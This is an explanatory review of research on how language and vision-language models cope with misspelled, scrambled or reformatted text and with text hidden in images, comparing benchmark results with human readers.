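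GPT-4 restored one sentence's scrambled opening, "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs ermtnoTuna", to "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters Tournament". The test sentences came from news published between March and August 2023, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them. The strongest models performed similarly when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place, but every model except GPT-4 did much worse when all the letters were scrambled.

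Fully scrambled words go well beyond what people read with ease. The letters of "tournament" can be arranged in 907,200 distinct ways, and Keller and colleagues' participants struggled to restore such words. A model that fails on this kind of text may therefore still handle everything people can read. Cao and colleagues did not run their own test with people.

A high score on the restoration task doesn't guarantee good performance on ordinary typing errors either, because the prompt includes a warning that the words are scrambled and an instruction to repair them, whereas a user who mistypes a question gives no such warning. Cao and colleagues also measured how well models answered questions about a scrambled passage, on a scale where 0% is the accuracy with random letters in place of the words and 100% is the accuracy with the original passage. GPT-4 scored 87.8%, so it lost about an eighth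 of the benefit of having a readable passage.

### Brittlebench and its four groups of changes

Romanou and colleagues ran a much broader test in Brittlebench, which they updated in October 2026. It applies four groups of perturbations:

- Word-level changes include typing errors, missing small words, split or merged words, and extra spaces.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text.
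- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing uses GPT-4o to reword the question.

The main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA (graduate-level science). The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The GPT-5 check described earlier found that 99.8% of the sampled items had kept all crucial information.

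The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for three of the models.

| Perturbation group | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Augmentation | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Clean accuracy | 78.6% | 74.0% | 43.5% |

Each loss comes from the most harmful perturbation in its group, so typical losses are smaller. Random extra spaces lowered Claude's accuracy by 6.5 points and typing errors lowered it by 4.3, but splitting or merging words lowered it by only 1.9. Paraphrasing raised Llama's accuracy by up to 3.2 points, perhaps because GPT-4o's rewording made the questions clearer.

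Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which they say many evaluators do because of limited computing resources. Its column therefore doesn't show how the model performs when it reasons for longer. The difference between Claude and GPT-5 on word-level changes is also uncertain. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% range was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5.

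Romanou and colleagues report that the largest average drop was about 21%. This matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B with quotation marks around the prompt, where accuracy fell from 43.5% to 21.9%, a loss of 21.6 percentage points, or about half the model's original score.

The typing-error test is fairly severe, since each word has a 50% chance of containing an error. In Hahn and colleagues' study, readers answered comprehension questions about as well as usual when half the words contained errors, but those errors were milder and the questions easier. Nobody has given Brittlebench's altered questions to people who hadn't seen the originals, so the gap between people and models on this test is unknown.

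### Changes in rankings

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change, even a swap between two adjacent models, so it shows little about how far the models moved. The rank correlation, which reflects the size of the change, falls from 1 to 0.94 after one adjacent swap and to 0.83 after three separate ones. It averaged 0.82 for typing errors and 0.67 for quotation marks, so these perturbations typically did more than swap one adjacent pair.

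Random variation between runs can also reorder models with similar scores. Running the clean benchmark twice would show how often this happens.

In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, a 2026 study of legal benchmarks, typing errors in every second, third or fourth word lowered the scores of three models by different amounts. According to the study, the differences may be large enough to change rankings. Adding more errors didn't always lower a model's score further.

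### How much of the variation comes from wording?

Brittleness is the share of the variance in a model's scores that occurs between wordings of the same question. Suppose a model answers four questions, each asked in five wordings.

| Question | Right answers out of 5 | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

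The model gets 10 of the 20 answers right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average variance within a question is 0.08, and the remaining 0.17 comes from differences between questions. Brittleness is 0.08 / 0.25, or 32%.

The same table could arise even if wording had no effect. Language models often choose their output partly at random, so a model might have an 80% chance of answering question 2 correctly in every wording. It could then get four of the five wordings right by chance, and the score would still count the failure as brittleness. Running every wording several times would separate the two effects:

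total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings + variance between runs

Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so their score combines the last two terms. They set Claude to always pick the most likely token, which should remove most of the randomness for that model.

Brittleness was around half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. It exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models now have similar ability on these two tests, so sensitivity to wording accounts for more of the variation.

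Guessing could also explain a high score, especially on GPQA's difficult science questions. If a model can't answer a question and its guess changes with the wording, nearly all its variance will be within questions. A high score can therefore mean either that rewording made the model fail questions it could otherwise answer, or that it was guessing from the start. The score also depends on the choice of perturbations, since harsher ones would raise it for every model.

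### Wrong answers and unreadable answers

The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. A model that merely misread the questions should still guess some of them correctly. A more likely explanation is that Llama often failed to give its answer in the required form. Brittlebench's scoring program accepts only an option inside a particular marker.

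In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025), Yao, Chen and colleagues made small changes to the spacing of multiple-choice questions, such as adding an extra space after "Answer:". On one benchmark, the accuracy of Gemma3 1B, a small Google model, fell from 43% to 0%. When they listed the permitted answers in the prompt and restricted the model's output to them, accuracy returned to just over 40%. The restriction adds no knowledge about the questions, so the model could still work out most of the answers it had got right before the spacing changed.

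In Brittlebench's code-writing tests, word-level changes reduced the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8% and that of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the errors into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", so a program wouldn't run even if its logic was right. A programmer would probably understand the request and correct the spelling.

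Format may affect the maths results too. Llama 3.3 70B scored 53.8% on the clean problems of GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.8% on the same benchmark. The larger model seems unlikely to be worse at arithmetic, so differences in prompting or in how the programs extracted the answers probably explain much of the gap.

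These failures still matter when another program has to use the answer, but they should not count as evidence that the model couldn't read the altered text. Researchers can separate them from reading failures by reporting how many answers they could not score.

### Which tasks lose the most?

Zhu and colleagues altered one word in ten and tested models on four benchmarks. These are the percentages of right answers for Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest of their four main models.

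| Task | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters | Filler words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 87.8 | 80.3 | 81.2 | 87.0 |
| Everyday physical knowledge | 89.2 | 72.5 | 72.1 | 88.4 |
| Choosing how a text continues | 86.3 | 69.3 | 70.8 | 87.3 |
| School maths problems | 84.5 | 70.6 | 56.9 | 84.0 |

Questions about a passage were the least affected, possibly because the passage often gives other clues to a misspelled word. A maths problem usually gives each number only once, and Zhu and colleagues found that damaged number tokens contributed most to failures on these problems.

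This raises doubts about the maths results. If a swap turned 48 into 84, the problem had a new right answer, and a model that solved the altered problem correctly would have been marked wrong. Brittlebench adds no typing errors to mathematical expressions. On the same set of maths problems, its word-level changes lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by only 3.2 points, but lowered the Qwen model's by 14.9.

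### Realistic typing errors in twelve languages

Random errors may also be harder for models than the ones people make. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built MulTypo, a program that imitates typing errors on each language's keyboard. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or omits a letter, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. Longer words are more likely to contain an error, and the program leaves numbers unchanged, including number words such as "three".

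On average, people thought the errors looked natural in 10 of 15 English sentences altered by MulTypo, and in fewer than 5 of 15 altered by a program that ignored keyboard layout. MulTypo also did better in the other languages except Arabic, where the difference could be due to chance.

The realism of the errors made a large difference. On maths problems with four errors for every ten words, one small Gemma model scored 42.7% with MulTypo's more realistic errors and 26.0% with the other program's. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have already seen realistic errors in their training text. If so, tests with random letters overestimate the harm done by ordinary typing errors.

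The researchers tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. The table shows the relative loss at an error rate of 10%, averaged over tasks and languages, for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models lost less in two of the three families. Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on unaltered text but did not make them more robust, and neither did adding more worked examples to the prompt.

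The loss also varied by language. At the same error rate, the Gemma models lost 10.6% of their score in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian, but gained 2% in English. Models were generally most robust in English and other languages that use the Latin alphabet. The Russian result shows that plenty of training text does not always prevent a large loss. The figures cover different sets of tasks for different languages, so small differences mean little.

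### When errors do no harm

In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) found several cases in which misspelling had no clear effect. They added typing errors, doubled letters or missing letters to 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions, and tested models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

On MMLU, accuracy fell as typing errors became more frequent, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini lost the most (10.6%). GPQA showed no clear trend. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, two small Gemma models scored slightly higher with errors than without. A few models also improved on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, while Phi-4 lost 9.8%.

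Kodavali and Singh suggest that the difficulty of the GPQA questions outweighs the effect of the errors. A model that is mostly guessing has few right answers to lose, and its score can rise by chance. A small drop in score is therefore good evidence of robustness only if the model did well on the clean questions. Even then, the score can stay the same while many answers change, as Tran's results showed.

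Some changes to text barely affect performance, even for models that score high on unaltered text. Filler words made little difference to the models that Zhu and colleagues tested. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 open models on identifying what a user wanted from a short request. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy on unaltered text, writing everything in lowercase caused no measurable loss, and removing punctuation had a negligible effect. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by about 2 points on average, and typing errors lowered it the most.

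### Do scale and reasoning solve the problem?

Larger models are more accurate on altered text, and the alterations usually lower their scores somewhat less. In Brittlebench, the worst word-level change lowered the Qwen models' scores by 9.3 points (12% of the clean score) at 4 billion parameters, 8.5 points (11%) at 8 billion and 7.5 points (9%) at 32 billion. Eight times as many parameters therefore reduced the relative loss by only about a quarter. Claude Opus 4.5, which is probably much larger, lost 8% of its score.

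High accuracy on clean text does not guarantee robustness either. In the intent-classification comparison, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best clean score of all 41 models, but it lost nearly nine times as many points to typing errors as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test used one random set of errors on 500 requests, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

Reasoning should help, because a model that writes out its working can restate a garbled question before answering it. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on questions with typing errors, missing small words and extra spaces.

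| | Clean | Altered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 92.0% | 89.2% | 2.8 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 93.0% | 90.6% | 2.4 points |

Reasoning removed only about a seventh of the loss. The scores are higher than in the main results partly because the researchers excluded questions for which their program could not extract an answer. A judge based on GPT-5 also rated the reasoning about 2 points out of 100 lower on altered questions, and better reasoning tended to accompany right answers. This fits the idea that an early misreading can carry through the rest of the reasoning.

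Zhu and colleagues found that keyboard errors and swapped letters lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, more when it used reasoning. With keyboard errors in one word in ten, its accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with a high level of reasoning. But the test used only 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, and the difference between 81.5% and 75.8% amounts to 23 questions. The results give reason to doubt that reasoning solves the problem, but they don't establish that it generally does harm.

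Zhu and colleagues tried correcting the questions first with spellcheckers, the models themselves and stronger models, but none of these methods consistently restored the lost accuracy. A corrector can replace a misspelled word with the wrong real word, which leaves no sign of the original error.

Scale and reasoning therefore do not seem to have removed the problem in models up to GPT-5.4. Developers have since released stronger models, and further improvement is likely because larger models tend to lose less accuracy. It is still unknown whether the best current models lose accuracy on text that people read easily. Researchers could find out by running Brittlebench on them with full reasoning and realistic errors.

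Developers can also train models on altered text. The training data for *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, included 5,131 altered questions with typing errors, mixed dialects, run-together words and other difficulties. The models were trained to answer the question the user had meant to ask. The developers also prepared a set of ambiguous misspellings, where the model should sometimes ask the user what they meant, but left this set out of the final training run.

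## Why do vision-language models miss text in pictures that people can read?

Vision-language models often miss text that lies in the broad light and dark areas of a picture, because finer detail interferes with reading it. In one test, people read such text in 96.3% of the pictures, while none of six recent models read it in more than 1%. When the researchers shrank the pictures, which removed the fine detail, the models read the same text at least 93.7% of the time. Shrinking helps less with photographs of complicated scenes, where a specially trained model has come closest to people.

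In these tests, the model receives the letters as part of a picture, whereas a language model receives look-alike characters in typed text as unfamiliar codes.

### Spliced characters and overlaid words

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, made two sets of pictures:

- For Chinese, they took 100 four-character idioms. A program cut the characters horizontally, vertically or diagonally and joined a piece of one to a piece of another.
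- For English, they took 100 eight-letter words and split each into halves, such as "hard" and "ware". The program printed one half in red and the other in green, on top of each other.

Ten native speakers read everything correctly. Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored at most 5.2% on the idioms and about 20% on the English words.

Hints made little difference. Telling GPT-5 that the picture showed an idiom raised its score from 0% to 5%, but the same hint lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score from 1% to 0%. Qwen2-VL-7B never got a whole idiom right, yet its answers were the most similar to the correct ones, so it probably recognised some individual characters. Some English words were also harder than others. The models got "keyboard" right in 55.6% of attempts and "hardware" in none, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overlapping strokes.

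A perfect human score doesn't show whether people read the pictures at once or had to puzzle over them. Splicing also removes part of each character, so readers probably relied on knowing the idioms. The English prompts told the models to answer without thinking, which may have hurt their performance. The more detailed prompt also described the halves as diagonally fused, although they lay on top of each other. Developers have since replaced these models, and the results for newer ones come from other tests.

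### Two texts in the same place

İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested whether models can read two texts that share the same space. Their dataset, DecoyBench, has 300 pictures in which thin sharp outlines spell one text and soft shading spells another of the same length. In the example that gave the paper its title, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

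The researchers showed every picture at 512 by 512 pixels and at 64 by 64. They tested two models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. With one prompt, they asked for all the text. With the other, they explained that there were two texts and told the model to ignore the outlines and focus on the shading, as if the picture were blurred. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole text was right. The table gives the percentage of texts read correctly, with the range across the six models.

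| Readers | Outlined text, 512 pixels | Shaded text, 512 pixels | Outlined text, 64 pixels | Shaded text, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7 | 96.3 | 0 | 98.7 |
| Models, simple prompt | 80.3 to 98.7 | 0 | 0 | 93.7 to 100 |
| Models, detailed prompt | 94.0 to 99.7 | 0 to 1.0 | 0 | 95.0 to 100 |

The detailed prompt made the Gemini models report nearly two texts per picture, but the second was usually unrelated to the shading. In some answers, a few letters were right and the model filled in the rest with plausible ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash's answers for the shaded text had an average similarity of 0.32 to the real text, where 1 means identical. This is weak evidence of partial reading, since two phrases of the same length share some letters by chance.

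People's score on the large pictures may be somewhat too high. Participants saw pictures at both sizes, and İncidelen and colleagues don't report the order. Someone who had already read "HAPPY HUMAN" in the small version would find it more easily in the large one. But this could hardly explain a gap of 95 points.

### Text in the shapes of a photograph

DecoyBench uses one style of lettering, while SquintBench contains real pictures with many styles. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, collected 1,076 pictures, mostly profile photos, from an online moderation system. The shapes, shadows and objects in these pictures form letters that people can read by squinting or stepping back. Nearly all the pictures contain both Chinese characters and Latin letters.

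The researchers score answers by average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS). For each text, it uses the edit distance between the model's transcription and the correct one:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

ANLS is the average similarity, here multiplied by 100. The similarity counts as 0 if about half the characters or more are wrong. A ten-character text with two wrong characters therefore scores 80, and one with seven wrong scores 0 instead of 30.

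Six people transcribed all the pictures and scored 98.6. The table shows the scores of five models on the original pictures and two smaller versions.

| Model | Original | One eighth of the width and height | 40 by 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |

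Size alone doesn't solve the problem, since the small Qwen model did slightly better than one with about 26 times as many parameters.

The models also failed in different ways. GPT-6 Astra scored zero on 947 of the original pictures, and for 561 of those it replied that it could not read the text or view the picture. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave that reply for the original pictures, but more than half of their failures were empty answers. GPT-6 Astra's score is therefore low partly because it often returned a refusal instead of a transcription, so it may not be worse at reading text than the others.

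SquintBench consists of cases that a model had trouble with in real use, and people wrote the reference transcriptions, so the collection favours pictures that people can read and models can't. It shows that many such pictures exist outside the laboratory, but not how often models miss text in ordinary pictures.

### Where the reading fails

Peng and colleagues looked for the cause inside Qwen3.5-9B. Like other vision-language models, it has an image encoder that turns the picture into visual tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that describes a small area of the picture. A language model then uses these tokens to write the answer.

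For part of the diagnosis, the researchers generated pictures in which they knew the exact position of every letter. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a picture has a given feature from the encoder's numbers. If a probe succeeds, those numbers contain the information, even if the model doesn't use it. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a picture with the feature above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

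1. The encoder's numbers reveal that text is present. On 500 pairs of pictures, with and without hidden text, the probes scored between 0.956 and 0.981. The researchers generated both pictures in a pair the same way, so the probes couldn't rely on other differences.
2. The numbers reveal only weakly which letters are present. With ten possible Chinese characters, the best probe scored 0.718. With ten possible Latin letters, it scored 0.612.
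3. Letters are easier to identify from the right part of the picture. When the researchers averaged the numbers only over the patches that the strokes covered, the probe scored 0.774. It scored 0.684 with random patches from the area around the text, which was still better than random patches from the whole picture.
4. Removing fine detail helps the whole model read. The researchers limited SquintBench pictures to 64 visual tokens each, and the model scored 29.2. When they also filtered out the fine detail, still with 64 tokens, it scored 67.0.

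In the third step, a set of patches that follows the strokes also reveals the shape of the letters. The researchers therefore moved the same set to a different place. The probe's score fell to 0.649, so shape alone doesn't explain the advantage.

Together, the steps suggest that the encoder captures some information about the letters, but that detail from the rest of the picture obscures it.

### What spatial frequency explains

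Spatial frequency describes how finely brightness varies across a picture. Sharp edges and textures have a high spatial frequency, and broad shading has a low one. In these tests, people can read letters made of low frequencies even when high frequencies are present, but the models usually can't.

Qwen3.5-9B scored 38.2 on one of the two smaller versions of SquintBench and 68.6 on the other. The number of visual tokens can't explain this difference. The model enlarges very small pictures before encoding them, so both versions reach the encoder at about 256 by 256 pixels and produce 64 tokens. The scores probably differ because the 40-by-40 version keeps less fine detail.

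Low contrast is an unlikely cause, because increasing local contrast lowered the score by half a point. Reducing the picture to three brightness levels raised the score by 10.8 points, but this also flattens textures, so the gain may not come from contrast.

In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with characters hidden in realistic scenes or in visual noise. Ten people read about 99% of them. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 3% to 5% of those in realistic scenes, but at least 87% of the same characters on a white background.

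Larger letters vary more slowly across the picture, so they have lower spatial frequencies and, as expected, were harder for models to read in noise. GLM-4.5V, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, read 75.7% of the small texts in noise but only 1.3% of the large ones. On a white background, it read 97.1% of the small texts and 93.1% of the large ones.

Tu and colleagues also measured which regions received the most attention in CLIP's image encoder, a type that many vision-language models use. On clean pictures, nearly all of these regions were on the characters. The share fell to 59.6% with a distracting background and rose to 73.7% when the researchers filtered out fine detail. This fits the explanation that misdirected attention causes the errors, but doesn't prove it, since filtering also changes the information the encoder extracts from each region.

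The number of visual tokens may matter too. When Peng and colleagues blurred the pictures without reducing the number of tokens (typically 400), the score rose from 26.4 to 39.3, far below the 67.0 they reached with 64 tokens. However, the 64-token experiment used a stronger filter, and reducing the tokens itself removes some detail, so these results don't fully separate the effect of token count from the effect of losing detail.

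Spatial frequency also doesn't explain well why models misread the spliced Chinese characters, because the strokes are as sharp as those in ordinary print. To read them, a model has to work out which fragments belong together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models lack the expectations about parts and wholes that people use to do this, but they didn't examine the models' internals.

### Why shrinking works better on DecoyBench

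Each DecoyBench picture has two texts that differ greatly in spatial frequency, one in thin outlines laid over another in large, soft letters. Shrinking the picture to 64 pixels erases the outlines, so that even people can't read them, and leaves only the soft letters visible.

Some of the detail in a photograph of a street or a face is as coarse as the letters, so shrinking the picture to any single size is unlikely to remove the scene and keep every stroke. The best size also depends on the letters, since a dense Chinese character needs more pixels than a large "O". This would explain why, even with shrinking, the best ordinary model scores about 30 points below people on SquintBench. It doesn't explain why Claude Opus 5 did worse with the smallest version.

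How strongly the hidden shape affects the picture also matters. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built FreqBlind, a test with 6,000 pictures at three strengths. Half contain four-letter words or pronounceable non-words, and half contain the shapes of animals and objects. The table gives the percentage that Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified.

| Hidden content | Version | Weak | Medium | Strong |
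|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Original | 0.1 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Words | 40 pixels wide | 9.1 | 68.8 | 82.9 |
| Shapes | Original | 1.1 | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| Shapes | 40 pixels wide | 2.8 | 18.1 | 37.4 |

Shrinking the pictures therefore nearly solves the task for strong words but hardly helps with weak shapes. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how well people read these pictures, so the weak shapes may also be too faint for people to make out.

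The model probably also uses its knowledge of the language to complete partly visible words, much as readers do with misspelled text. Rearranging the letters of real words into meaningless strings lowered accuracy on the shrunken pictures by 34.8 percentage points. Some of that drop may have a visual cause, because rearranging the letters also changes where each one sits in the scene.

### Conflicting results on HC-Bench

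The claim that shrinking the pictures solves the problem comes largely from *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025). Its test, HC-Bench, has 112 generated pictures, half with hidden text and half with hidden objects. Eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, identified between 0% and 5.4% of the hidden content at full size. When the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the scores rose to between 91% and 100%. Prompting the models to zoom or adjust the contrast, without changing the pictures, did not help.

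Later tests on HC-Bench found much smaller gains from shrinking:

- Liu and colleagues tried five sizes on 84 of the pictures with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The best scores were 30.4% for objects and 57.1% for text.
- Peng and colleagues tested five models on the 56 text pictures, and the best score was 33.9%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model. It scored 17.0% on the original pictures and only 2.7% after shrinking.

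Differences in models and scoring may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues had people judge the answers on HC-Bench and accepted a general category such as "face", while Liu and colleagues used automatic matching that sometimes required a specific name. In the original procedure, a model that failed the first question got a second one naming the hidden content. If this second question was also used with the shrunken pictures, a "yes" could have counted as a success. But the models rarely said yes to the same hint when the pictures were full size, so the hint can't be the whole explanation.

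HC-Bench may also be too hard for people. In Peng and colleagues' study, two readers who were allowed to squint recovered only 35.7% of the hidden text on average. Two readers are too few to be sure, but the result makes HC-Bench a weak basis for claims about text that people can read. The evidence that people can read the hidden text is much better for DecoyBench and SquintBench.

### Training a model to read the original picture

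Shrinking requires someone to choose a size for each picture. Peng and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the original directly. They used two copies of the model:

1. The student sees only the original picture and writes a transcription.
2. The teacher, a copy that doesn't change, sees the original, a version at one eighth of the size and the correct transcription.
3. For each token of the student's answer, the teacher assigns a probability to the possible next tokens.
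4. A program adjusts the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the correct answer alone, because they also show which other characters look plausible. After training, the student works without the teacher or the smaller picture.

The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce the correct transcriptions. OCRBench is scored out of 1,000 and the other tests out of 100.

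| Test | Before training | Teacher method | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SquintBench | 26.5 | 88.6 | 72.5 |
| Questions about diagrams (AI2D) | 86.7 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| Questions about documents (DocVQA) | 95.9 | 93.0 | 64.7 |
| Reading text in pictures (OCRBench) | 879 | 833 | 722 |

The teacher method closed most of the gap to the human score of 98.6 but lowered scores on the other tests by about 1 to 5 percentage points. That loss is modest for a system that specialises in finding hidden text, though developers of a general assistant may not accept it.

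Both parts of the teacher's extra information were necessary. The student scored 41.8 when that information was only the correct transcription, and 54.7 when it was only the smaller picture.

The training results also suggest that most of the problem lies in how the image encoder represents the letters. Adjusting only the language model raised the SquintBench score to 29.3, while adjusting only the encoder raised it to 71.1. Full training raised the score of the probe for Chinese characters from 0.718 to 0.975.

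The method works better for some models than for others. InternVL 3.5-8B rose from 12.1 to 73.4, ahead of ordinary fine-tuning at 60.9. Ministral 3-3B reached only 12.5, compared with 48.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. Its teacher often failed to use the transcription and produced other text, such as a description of a book when the correct text was an author's name.

### Models that can resize pictures themselves

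A model can learn to adjust how it looks at a picture, much as people do. In *VACoT*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to call simple tools before answering. It can crop, resize, rotate, flip or smooth a picture, or trace its edges, and then look at the result.

On HC-Bench, this model read 74.1% of the hidden text, compared with 4.5% for the model it was based on. It identified 48.2% of the hidden objects, compared with 0.9%. It resized 67.8% of the HC-Bench pictures but 19.2% of those in a test of ordinary text, so it had learned to some extent when resizing was useful. However, its training included pictures with hidden text, which the models in most comparisons had probably seen much less often.

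Xu and colleagues also wrote AdvOCR, a set of 100 difficult questions about text in pictures. Their model answered 55% correctly with its tools and 22% without them. GPT-5 scored 17%, but the researchers had chosen questions that it got wrong, so its score is a poor measure of its general ability.

In a position paper, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that tools can't give a model real sight. In their view, the encoder discards spatial detail before the language model starts to reason, and reasoning in words can't restore it. The results on hidden text partly support this view, since prompts that only describe what to look for hardly help. But a resized picture goes through the encoder again, which gives the language model new evidence and lets it read text it would otherwise miss, whether or not that counts as real sight.

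Showing a model several versions of a picture also means having to choose among its answers. Chen and Soydaner showed Qwen2-VL-2B seven versions of each HC-Bench picture and reported a score of 98.2%, but they counted a picture as solved if any of the seven answers was right. In real use, nobody would know which answer to trust. Liu and colleagues tried the same approach on the shapes in FreqBlind. At least one answer was right for 45.1% of the pictures, but the most common answer was right for only 19.4%.

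Extra views can also lead models to report things that aren't there. Liu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B shrunken versions of 10,000 ordinary photographs and asked it to name the hidden animal or object, or to answer "none". The model reported something hidden in 10.5% of them. The prompt said the picture contained something hidden, which probably encouraged false reports.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

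People in several of these tests could squint, move back and take their time, while most models received one fixed picture. Participants in Tu and colleagues' study also noticed the background first, then changed how they viewed the picture. People in the object-recognition experiments described earlier, however, typically saw a picture for only a fifth of a second.

The comparison is a fair test of whether a model misses text that its users can read, because users can squint too. To show that human vision is better at a glance, researchers would have to limit people's viewing time and distance, which none of these studies reports doing.

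The fixed view explains most of the gap on DecoyBench, since the models can read the shaded text at 64 pixels and the outlined text at 512. Showing a model both sizes and combining its answers would probably recover both texts, although İncidelen and colleagues didn't try this. The fixed view explains less of the gap on SquintBench. When Qwen3.5-9B received the original and the smaller version together, it scored 59.0, still about 40 points below people. However, people can pick the best distance for each picture, while the model got the same reduction every time.

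The human samples are small. Zhang and colleagues, Tu and colleagues, and İncidelen and colleagues each tested ten people, and only two people saw each DecoyBench picture. That is enough to show that some people can read the text, and gaps of 70 points or more are too large to depend on a few unusual readers. But the samples are too small to show much about how reading varies with eyesight, age or experience. People in DecoyBench also knew to look for text and knew that a picture might contain more than one piece of it. Someone who glanced at the same picture without being told this might notice only the outlines, as the models did.

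## How do the limits for pictures and for text differ?

A distorted photograph usually has one limit, the point at which people can no longer make out the object. Altered text has two, because people must be able to read it and it must still mean the same thing. A single edit can reverse a text's meaning and leave it readable. Pictures and text also have no shared unit of severity. In one 2026 test, every model lost less accuracy at the strongest of five levels of picture noise than at the weakest of five levels of spelling errors.

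### Gradual loss and sudden changes

A program can blur a photograph by 5, 5.1 or 5.2 pixels, and each step removes a little more detail. Ordinary distortions don't depend on what the picture shows, so they rarely turn one object into another. Heavy blur can make a dog unrecognizable, but it hardly ever makes the dog look like a cat. A picture's meaning can change too, as with the handwritten 3 that became a 5, but this usually takes a targeted change.

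Text has no such small steps. "Now" either becomes "not" or it doesn't, and a random typing error can make that change by accident. The two limits of text combine as follows:

share who recover the content = share who can read the words × share of those who get the original content from them

Suppose 70% of people can read a set of badly scrambled sentences, and 98% of those readers get the original meaning, so about 69% of people recover it. A set of synonym substitutions could have the same 69% rate even though everyone can read every word, because the substitutions change the meaning for some readers. Asking people to copy out the words would show that the scrambled sentences are hard to read, but it would not detect the changes in meaning caused by the synonyms.

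### What lets people fill the gaps

People can make sense of damaged pictures and text because both are redundant, meaning that one part often repeats or predicts another. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so the eye can average out some noise. An object's outline often remains visible when its colour is lost. The scene also limits what an object could be, so a blurred shape on a road is probably a vehicle.

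In text, readers can recover a damaged word largely from its spelling. Five letters can form 11.9 million strings, but only about one in a thousand is an English word, so a damaged word usually has few plausible corrections. Grammar and context rule out most of the remaining alternatives.

Both text and pictures contain details that are rarely repeated, such as a house number or the word "not" in a sentence, or a small label in a photograph. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark of altered charts, found a similar problem with colour. Strong fading left the charts almost monochrome, and people often underestimated how much of the colour needed to trace the data had been lost.

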